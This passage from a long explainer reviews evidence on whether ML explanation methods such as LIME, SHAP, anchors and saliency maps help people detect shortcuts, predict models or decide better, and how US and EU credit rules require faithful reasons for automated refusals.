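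The researchers also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend dog classifiers for use. On a scale from 1 to 5, the median rating for a model with a shortcut was 4 without explanations and 3 with SmoothGrad, so SmoothGrad made people more cautious but did not lead them to reject the model. When the researchers warned people about possible shortcuts, the medians were again 4 and 3, but the difference was not statistically significant. The median fell to 2 only with TCAV. This method tests how much a model relies on a concept the user chooses, so the user has to suspect the right concept.

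The study did not include LIME, LRP or BETA, and it covered only images. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes another way to measure whether explanations reveal unknown shortcuts, and argues that some explanations may do so.

### Explanations of equally accurate models

Most models have no planted feature and no readable weights. Spieker, Betten and Gotlieb (2026), in *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set*, check instead whether explanations are consistent with how models behave. They trained 85 models on each of two datasets, California house prices and wine quality, and kept those whose error was within 15% of the best model's, which left 16 for houses and 27 for wine. They then used SHAP and LIME to explain predictions for up to 50 inputs per dataset, and counted how often the explanations broke five rules.

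| Rule | Houses, SHAP | Houses, LIME | Wine, SHAP | Wine, LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changing the top feature matters more than changing the bottom one | 6% | 6% | 26% | 20% |
| If two models share a top feature, changing it moves both outputs the same way | 1% | 2% | 14% | 14% |
| If two models have different top features, each is more sensitive to its own | 76% | 72% | 66% | Too few cases |
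| Changing a low-ranked feature has little effect | 33% | 30% | 28% | 26% |
| The effects of the top two features are in proportion to their attributions | 51% | 33% | 70% | 69% |

A random ranking would break the first rule about half the time, so both methods provide information about which features matter. The sizes of the attributions are much less reliable for predicting the effect of a change.

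But an explanation can break a rule and still be correct. Suppose a model outputs 2x₁ + x₂, the features are independent, and x₁ has its average value. SHAP measures how far each feature's value moves the output from the average, so it correctly gives x₁ an attribution of 0. Yet changing x₁ affects the output twice as much as changing x₂ by the same amount, so SHAP would break the first and fourth rules.

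The third rule applies only when two models have different top features. This happened in 10–12% of comparisons using SHAP, but with LIME it happened in 3% of comparisons for houses and fewer than 1% for wine. Spieker and colleagues could not tell whether one feature really dominated in all 27 wine models or LIME failed to show differences between them.

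## What people do with explanations

A faithful explanation is of little use if the reader draws the wrong conclusion from it. Simulated users, like those in LIME's early tests, apply explanations exactly as instructed, but real people may misread them, ignore them or trust them too much. Studies with real participants usually measure whether people can predict a model's output, recognise a bad model, or make better decisions with a model's help.

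Suppose a bank's model refuses every applicant who has missed two or more payments. A loan officer who learns this rule from an explanation can predict every refusal. But the officer can't tell from the rule whether the model is bad, because that depends on how many of those applicants would have repaid. Even after learning that one in five would have, the officer can't make better decisions without knowing which ones. People can also reject bad models without understanding them, since someone who distrusts every model will reject all the bad ones.

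### Choosing, repairing and rejecting classifiers

Ribeiro and colleagues ran three studies of LIME with human participants. In the first, crowd workers chose between two versions of the newsgroup classifier that separates Christianity from atheism. One version used misleading features, such as the word "Posting", and the researchers trained the other after removing many of these features by hand.

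| Classifier | Accuracy on newsgroup test posts | Accuracy on new web pages |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.0% | 57.3% |
| Cleaned | 88.6% | 69.0% |

Workers saw two classifiers' explanations side by side, each of up to six words, for six posts. The better classifier had lower test accuracy, but the workers were good at picking it, especially when LIME produced the explanations and submodular pick selected the posts. A simpler method that removes influential words one by one also worked well, so much of the benefit probably came from seeing any list of influential words.

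In the second study, workers tried to repair the original classifier. Ten people each read explanations of ten posts and marked words that seemed irrelevant to religion, and the researchers retrained the classifier without those words. Five new workers then cleaned each of the ten resulting classifiers, which produced 50, and a third round produced 250. Average accuracy rose on the new web pages, which the workers had never seen. Three rounds took just under 11 minutes of work per classifier. This is good evidence because the study measured the repaired classifiers' accuracy rather than the workers' opinions. But a misleading column in a medical table would be much harder to spot than a word like "Posting", which clearly has nothing to do with religion.

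The third study used a classifier that distinguished wolves from huskies. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained it on 20 photographs in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did, so it learned to detect snow. They showed its predictions for ten photographs to 27 graduate students who had all taken a graduate course in machine learning. The classifier was wrong about two of the photographs, a husky in snow and a wolf without snow. The students said whether they trusted the classifier and how they thought it worked, then answered again after seeing LIME's explanations of the same predictions.

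| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow or the background as a possible feature | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The change is large, but the study had no control group that saw something other than the explanations the second time. Some students might have noticed the snow just by looking at the photographs again. The study also didn't include a good classifier, so it can't show whether the explanations made students more discerning or just more suspicious.

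In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company selling dog-breed classifiers. Participants rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend each classifier. When the explanations were plain gradients or SmoothGrad, the median rating was 4 for a normal model and 2 for one that relied on image backgrounds. With integrated gradients, it was 3 for both. Most participants noticed that the maps for the background-reliant model highlighted unexpected areas, yet some still recommended it. Participants rejected a model trained on wrong labels more firmly, but mainly because they could see that its predictions were wrong.

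### Reading BETA's rules

Lakkaraju and colleagues tested whether people could use BETA's rules to reason about a neural network that diagnosed depression. Each of 33 participants saw a description of the network, produced by BETA or by one of two older rule-based methods, and answered five questions. One question was whether a 65-year-old woman was certain to be labelled healthy and, if not, what else would have to be true. Under the seven rules shown earlier, she would be certain to be labelled healthy only if she also had no insomnia, melancholy, tiredness or family history of depression.

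| Description | Correct answers | Average time per question |
|---|---|---|
| BETA | 94.5% | 160 seconds |
| Interpretable decision sets | 89.2% | 231 seconds |
| Bayesian decision lists | 83.7% | 369 seconds |
| BETA, interactive version | 98.3% | 78 seconds |

If the first three groups were equal in size, each gave 55 answers, and BETA led decision sets by about three answers. A separate group of 11 people tested the interactive version. The researchers simulated the interaction by defining the regions with features that suited each question. The result therefore shows how much the right features help, but not whether users would choose those features themselves.

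Lakkaraju and colleagues (2019) marked answers by whether they followed from the rules. The study therefore tests how well people read the rules, not whether the rules are true of the network. Someone who read the rules perfectly would still be wrong about the network whenever the rules did not match it.

The researchers had planned a similar comparison with LIME, but early participants found such questions almost impossible to answer from LIME's explanations. The researchers instead asked 12 people which method they would prefer for these questions, and all 12 chose the rules. This is unsurprising, since the questions were about groups of patients and LIME explains individual predictions.

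### Predicting a model's output

In their study of anchors, Ribeiro and colleagues asked 26 students to predict what several models would do with new cases, then compared the predictions with the models' actual outputs. Students could also answer "I don't know". The table shows the results for a model that predicted whether a person earned over $50,000. The third column of figures, the product of the first two, gives the approximate share of all cases that students predicted correctly.

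| Explanations seen | Answered | Correct when answered | Correct overall | Seconds per prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.6% | 54.8% | 44% | 29.8 |
| One from LIME | 89.2% | 68.3% | 61% | 28.5 |
| One anchor | 43.1% | 100.0% | 43% | 13.0 |
| Two from LIME | 78.5% | 89.9% | 71% | 37.8 |
| Two anchors | 62.3% | 87.4% | 54% | 10.5 |

Students who saw one anchor made no wrong predictions, because they answered only when the anchor clearly applied. Students who saw one LIME explanation predicted more cases correctly overall but got 28% of all cases wrong. By the same calculation, students also made more correct predictions overall with LIME in the other three tasks, although their predictions were usually more precise with anchors. The better method depends on whether a wrong prediction is worse than no prediction.

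Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, point out that when people are tested on predicting a model's outputs, letting them skip cases favours explanations that cover few cases. People can also score well without understanding the model by guessing the true label, because an accurate model usually outputs that label. Hase and Bansal therefore required an answer for every case and used equal numbers of correct and incorrect model outputs. In one test, students predicted outputs for new inputs before and after studying explanations of other examples. In the other, they predicted the model's output for an altered version of an explained input.

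Across 2,166 responses, LIME improved accuracy by 11 percentage points on income data, from an average of about 71%, but by only 1 point on film reviews. Anchors improved accuracy by 5 and 2 points respectively, but neither gain was statistically significant. The margins of error were about 9 points, so the study could have missed moderate benefits.

An anchor may not help students predict how a model will label an altered review. In one example, the model rated "A bittersweet film" positive, and the anchor was the word "bittersweet". When that word was changed to "teary", the model rated the review negative. The anchor no longer applied, so it gave students no reason to expect that label.

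The students also rated how well each explanation showed the model's reasons, which is a measure of plausibility. They gave LIME the highest average rating of the five methods for both kinds of data, although it clearly helped with only one. Hase and Bansal found no evidence that students predicted outputs better when they rated an explanation more highly.

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, repeated the husky experiment with the missing control groups. They tested whether people could predict the classifier's output, rather than asking whether they trusted it. Crowd workers studied five photographs with the model's predictions, predicted its output for seven new ones without explanations, and repeated this twice with different photographs. In the control groups, some workers saw no explanations and others saw maps of visually striking areas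 unrelated to the model. Two other tasks used leaves from two plant families and photographs of two fox species that a standard network often confused. The table shows the percentage of correct predictions in the last round.

| Explanation | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9 | 78.6 | 58.8 |
| Map unrelated to the model | 61.4 | 80.2 | 48.5 |
| Plain gradient | 73.3 | 82.4 | 58.2 |
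| SmoothGrad | 78.0 | 86.3 | 61.4 |
| Integrated gradients | 73.2 | 85.3 | 58.3 |
| Gradient times input | 67.9 | 79.5 | 62.6 |
| Occlusion | 78.1 | 82.9 | 55.1 |
| Grad-CAM | 84.1 | 82.4 | 54.1 |

Grad-CAM, occlusion and SmoothGrad clearly helped people predict the husky classifier's decisions. Explanations can therefore reveal such a shortcut even in a controlled experiment, although this one did not include LIME. No method helped with the foxes. Colin and colleagues suspect that a map showing where to look is not enough when both animals look similar in the highlighted areas. A map that highlights a fox's ears doesn't show whether their shape, size or colour mattered. Scores on a version of pixel flipping did not predict which methods would help people.

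According to Adebayo and colleagues, a 2020 study by Alqaraawi and others found that layer-wise relevance propagation improved people's understanding of an image classifier but gave them only limited help in predicting the classifier's output on new images.

### Data scientists and misleading charts

Experts can misuse explanations too. In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues watched 11 data scientists examine an income model that had six common problems. For example, the researchers had replaced the ages of 10% of the high earners with 38, the average age, which made predicted income spike at that age. Participants used charts from either SHAP or a generalized additive model, which people can read directly. They identified 2.5 of the six problems on average, but rated their confidence in understanding the charts at 5.6 out of 7. One participant noticed the spike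 and accepted it, saying, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense."

The researchers then surveyed 197 data scientists and showed about half of them charts with the feature names rearranged, so that the least important features appeared to be the most important. Those who saw the altered charts were less confident that the model was reasonable, but they did not differ significantly from the others in how often they voiced suspicions or how ready they thought the model was for use. About two-thirds of all participants rated the model's readiness favourably.

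### Better decisions or more reliance?

Understanding a model better doesn't necessarily lead to better decisions. Kaur and colleagues describe an experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and others in which people found it easier to anticipate the predictions of a model with few features, but were no more willing to follow them. Showing people how a model worked could even make them follow its mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to process.

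LIME has done little to improve people's decisions. *Explainable Deep Learning*, a field guide published in 2020 and since updated, describes a 2021 study by Jesus and others in which people decided faster with explanations from methods such as LIME and SHAP. Their accuracy fell slightly, but not significantly.

*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) tested explanations written by the language model GPT-4o. Its 320 participants judged whether people had high incomes or whether students would pass a course. Everyone saw GPT-4o's prediction, and three-quarters also saw a written explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. The explanations did not significantly affect accuracy. Neutral explanations made people follow the predictions significantly more often, and an exploratory analysis suggested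 that much of the increase came from following wrong predictions.

Explanations can make people rely on a model more without making their decisions more accurate. Suppose a model is right in 75 of 100 yes-or-no cases. Without explanations, people follow it in 60 of the cases it gets right and 10 of those it gets wrong. They overrule the other 15 mistakes, so they make 75 correct decisions. If explanations lead them to follow six more right predictions and six more wrong ones, they follow the model in 82 cases instead of 70 but still make 75 correct decisions.

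Explanations can also make people more confident without making them more accurate. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants answered 49.8% of questions correctly after seeing an AI system's answer and 48.8% after also seeing an explanation. Their average confidence rose from 3.61 to 3.81.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found a small benefit from written explanations. They raised the share of correct advice that people followed from 69.9% to 74.6%, with no measurable fall in how often people overruled wrong advice. According to the paper, this doesn't show that explanations helped people distinguish right advice from wrong. Following advice more often helps if the advice is usually right, but could do harm if the model is less accurate.

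These three 2026 experiments did not test LIME, BETA, LRP or gradients, so they are only indirect evidence about those methods. But Marusich and colleagues cite a 2022 meta-analysis by Schemmer and others, which found that explanations based on features or rules often improve decisions no more than the prediction alone. They also cite an exception, a 2024 experiment on mushroom picking in which explanations did improve decisions.

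The extra reliance may occur because people treat the mere presence of an explanation as a sign of competence, instead of judging its content. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026), a critical review, argues this and recommends requiring users to consider why a recommendation might be wrong before they accept it. Information about a model's uncertainty may be more useful than an explanation. In a 2024 experiment that Marusich and colleagues cite, people made better decisions when they saw this information than when they saw only the prediction.

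## Whether an approximation can give the reason for a decision

Rudin argues that nobody should rely on explanations of black boxes for decisions on matters such as bail, parole or medical treatment. An explanation simpler than the black box can't match it everywhere, so it is sometimes wrong. Such errors are unacceptable when a decision can take away people's freedom or damage their health. Models that people can read directly are often just as accurate, so organisations should use those instead.

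### Must an explanation be wrong somewhere?

Rudin argues that an explanation that matched the model perfectly could replace the model. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong the other 10%, and users who can't tell when it is wrong can't trust it at all.

BETA's rules gave about 15 in 100 people a different label than the neural network did. But a bank could detect such mismatches, because it has the model's label for every applicant and can compare it with the rule's. It could then withhold the rule from applicants whose labels differ, although they would be left without a reason.

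A rule can match every decision a model makes and still cite a factor the model doesn't use. Suppose a bank's model refuses everyone who has missed two or more payments, and by coincidence these are exactly the applicants who moved house in the past year. The rule "refuse anyone who moved house in the past year" matches every decision, but the model ignores addresses. Rudin thinks the news organisation ProPublica made this kind of mistake about COMPAS, a score that US courts use. ProPublica fitted a linear model that included race to COMPAS scores and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin answers that COMPAS seems to be nonlinear and may not use race at all, since the apparent dependence could come from race's correlation with age and criminal history in the data.

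However, an explanation that is wrong somewhere can still be right about the case in question. In the earlier network with one ReLU unit, the score was 1 minus twice the unit's activation. For the refused applicant, and for everyone else whose debts (in tens of thousands of dollars) and missed payments add up to at least 4, this is the same as

score = 9 − 2 × debts − 2 × missed payments.

The formula gives the applicant's score of −1 exactly. It also correctly shows that the total must fall below 4.5 for approval. For somebody who owes $10,000 and has missed one payment, it gives 5 instead of 1, but that doesn't make it a worse explanation of this refusal.

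This reply is sound in principle, but a large network has very many such regions, and a user needs to know how far each one extends, which LIME doesn't show. Its surrogates often fail even at the explained input, as Koriche and colleagues found in all 160 predictions they tested.

Gradients and LRP avoid the objection differently, because they don't imitate the model. A gradient is the exact slope of the output, and LRP's basic rule divides the score exactly if the network has no biases. The zero gradient for the flagged payment was correct, but it would be wrong to conclude from it that the warning signs had no effect. Shanklin and colleagues support this reply with their point that an attribution doesn't determine what claim should be drawn from it.

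Numbers that add up exactly to the model's score can still be useless, so defenders of a method must also show that the quantity it computes answers the user's question. Rudin separately objects that a correct explanation can leave out too much to make sense. For example, the maps of evidence for "Siberian husky" and for "transverse flute" looked essentially the same for one photograph of a dog.

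### How much do the errors matter?

*The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) contrasts high-stakes decisions with tasks such as handwriting recognition and online advertising, and argues that even one false positive or false negative could be too many when the stakes are high. But readable models make mistakes too, so their errors need to be compared with those of black-box models.

Suppose a readable model gets 100 of 1,000 loan decisions wrong. A black box gets only 80 wrong, but 50 of the applicants it rejects receive a wrong explanation. With the black box, 20 fewer people get a wrong decision, but 50 may be unable to challenge theirs properly. Which is worse depends on how much harm each error does. If the readable model also got only 80 decisions wrong, the black box would have no benefit to offset its wrong explanations. Rudin's case therefore depends heavily on whether readable models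 are as accurate as black boxes.

Rudin also describes problems with complex models that better explanations would not fix. COMPAS requires more than 130 factors. If each factor independently has a 1% chance of being entered wrongly, about 73% of the forms will contain an error, compared with 3% for a model with three factors. COMPAS also ignores the seriousness of the current charge, so judges must take it into account themselves. They could notice the omission from a list of the factors, but the list would not show them how much to adjust the score.

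### Are readable models as accurate?

Rudin's main example is a model that predicts whether someone will be arrested within two years. It predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. On data from Broward County, Florida, its rates of correct and incorrect predictions were similar to those of COMPAS.

An algorithm called CORELS (Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists) produced these rules. It minimises

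share of cases misclassified + λ × number of rules.

With λ = 0.01, an extra rule must reduce the error by at least one percentage point. CORELS found the best possible list for the Florida data in under a minute. Its rules look like BETA's, but they can't misdescribe the model because they are the model. CORELS learns them from what happened to people instead of from a black box's labels.

The comparison with COMPAS is weak evidence about complex models. Experts designed COMPAS from surveys, and Rudin says its documentation indicates that people could interpret it if the company published it. Matching COMPAS therefore shows only that this secret score has no advantage over three public rules. Rudin's other evidence is more relevant. Studies of re-arrest found interpretable methods about as accurate as standard machine-learning methods across many types of crime. In a project to predict failures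 in New York City's electrical grid, algorithms differed in performance by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Interpreting the results helped the team correct the data, which significantly improved the predictions.

This evidence dates from 2019 or earlier, and Rudin limits the claim mainly to structured data with meaningful features, such as a loan application. For images, she accepts that deep learning is much more accurate, but argues that designers can build in some forms of interpretability without losing accuracy. Her definition of interpretability is broad, ranging from models in which people understand how all the variables work together to models with a light constraint, such as an output that must rise with one of the variables. A network with that constraint might lose no accuracy, but people still couldn't follow how it reached a decision, so they might want a post-hoc explanation.

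Open-ended language tasks are even harder. No short list of rules can answer questions about an unfamiliar contract as well as a large language model can, and nobody can follow such a model's reasoning by reading its weights. Rudin concedes that some high-stakes tasks may need a black box, but she had not encountered such a task in her work on healthcare, criminal justice, energy and finance.

She proposes banning black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate readable model exists. A weaker proposal would require organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate readable methods are on the same task. This would at least provide evidence about accuracy for each use, in place of a general argument.

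### What a US lender must tell a refused applicant

US lenders must give a reason for every refusal, whatever kind of model they use. *Comment for 1002.9*, the CFPB's official interpretation of the rules on credit notices, requires the reasons to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The lender may not omit a principal reason, even a factor such as the age of a car whose connection with creditworthiness is unclear to the applicant. America's Credit Unions explains that it is not enough to say only that the applicant's score was too low. Because the rules require reasons that are faithful to the model and not just plausible, "Moved house in the past year" would not be acceptable in the earlier example, where the model never scored it.

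In 2022 the CFPB issued a circular saying that lenders could not excuse themselves by pointing to a model "too complicated or opaque to understand" (ABA Banking Journal, 2022). The agency withdrew the circular in May 2025 (CFPB, *Withdrawn Guidance*), but the duty remains. Shanklin and colleagues note that the withdrawal did not affect the statute or the official interpretation, and that a 2026 rule kept the notice requirement while changing other parts of the regulation. Colorado will add its own requirements on 1 January 2027. Banks there will have to show customers all the data that AI used to deny them a loan and give them a way to correct inaccuracies (Crosman, 2026, *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks*).

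### From a ranking to a reason

The CFPB doesn't prescribe one method for selecting reasons. A creditor may, for example, compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average among applicants whose total score was at or slightly above the passing score, and pick the factors where the applicant fell furthest below that average.

The readable loan model from the beginning shows why the comparison matters. Its score was 0.5 + 0.5 × income − 0.5 × debts − 1 × missed payments, and the refused applicant earned $40,000, owed $30,000 and had missed two payments. Suppose applicants who just pass earn $50,000, owe $40,000 and have missed 0.9 payments on average. A strong applicant earns $100,000, owes $10,000 and has missed no payments. The table shows how much each factor raises or lowers the refused applicant's score relative to three reference points.

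| Reference point | Income | Debts | Missed payments | Top two reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero for every factor | +2 | −1.5 | −2 | Missed payments, debts |
| Applicants who just pass | −0.5 | +0.5 | −1.1 | Missed payments, income |
| Strong applicant | −3 | −1 | −2 | Income, missed payments |

All these numbers are exact. The first row equals gradient times input, and by that measure the applicant's debts are a reason for refusal, even though the applicant owes less than people who barely pass.

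A black box may not assign separate points to each factor. Researchers at the US bank Wells Fargo therefore proposed a procedure based on baseline Shapley (B-Shap), a version of SHAP. It groups related features into factors that a lender can name in a notice, such as credit history, and uses an approved applicant's profile as the reference. It then calculates each factor's Shapley value for the difference in the log-odds of default between that profile and the refused applicant's. The lender lists the factors with the largest values in the notice.

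Shanklin and colleagues find good reasons to choose a reference close to the approval line. The notice has to explain why the lender refused the application instead of approving it, and one of the CFPB's example methods uses applicants who just pass. This reference also helps people see where they fell short. The Wells Fargo procedure allows this choice, but the researchers' illustration uses a favourable profile at the 75th percentile of each predictor.

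How to treat factors that act together is still an open question. In an example from Shanklin and colleagues, a short credit history and high use of available credit raise the log-odds of default by 4, but only when both are present. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, each on its own. B-Shap splits the 4 equally between the first two factors, so a notice with two reasons names late payments and inquiries. Yet correcting either the credit history or the credit use alone would remove the full 4. If the record of credit use were wrong, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

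Dividing the effect among factors avoids counting it twice, but the notices are partly meant to help people correct errors and improve their applications. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that a lender using this ranking must explain why shares of the score should determine which reasons it discloses. A notice with four reasons would avoid the problem here because it would name all four factors.

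Even a lender who knew exactly how a readable model worked would still have to choose a reference and decide how to treat joint effects. Readability would make those choices easier to check, which matters because a model's owner can give harmless-looking explanations for decisions made on harmful grounds.

### The European right to an explanation

In the European case, C-203/22, an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The customer had a good credit score, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025). The customer asked for an explanation under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law.

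The CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the court's summary of its judgment, describes a higher standard than the US rules. The customer must be able to understand which personal data the company used and how, whereas a US notice need not explain how a factor affected the decision. Giving the customer the algorithm is not enough, because the explanation must be concise and intelligible. If the company believes the explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to the authority or court, which decides how much the customer may see.

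Rudin had complained that it was unclear whether explanations under the GDPR had to be accurate, complete or faithful. The judgment partly answers this by requiring an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied". A surrogate that matches the black-box model's decisions but relies on different factors would not meet that requirement.

The court also suggests telling people how far different data would have changed the result. A bank can work this out by rerunning its own model with different data, so it needs no approximation. For example, the refused loan applicant would have scored +1 and received the loan if they had missed no payments. Rudin doubts that such statements are enough, partly because the smallest change needed for a different result may vary from person to person. Paying off debts may be easier for one applicant and earning more for another.

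Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, as quoted in Springlex's *Article 86 Right to explanation of individual decision-making* (2024), also entitles people to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. The organisation that uses the system must provide these explanations, but the article doesn't specify how accurate they must be. It covers decisions based on the outputs of certain high-risk systems, so it can apply even when a person makes the final decision. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the high-risk list includes systems that assess people's creditworthiness, but not those used to detect financial fraud.

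It is unclear whether a refused applicant can use Article 86 yet. The AI Act has applied in general since 2 August 2026, and *Article 113*, which sets the dates, does not list Article 86 among the postponed provisions. But according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), the July 2026 amendments postponed the rules for high-risk systems of this kind until 2 December 2027. The postponed rules include the provision that classifies systems as high-risk, on which Article 86 depends. The GDPR right that the court interpreted in 2025 already applies.
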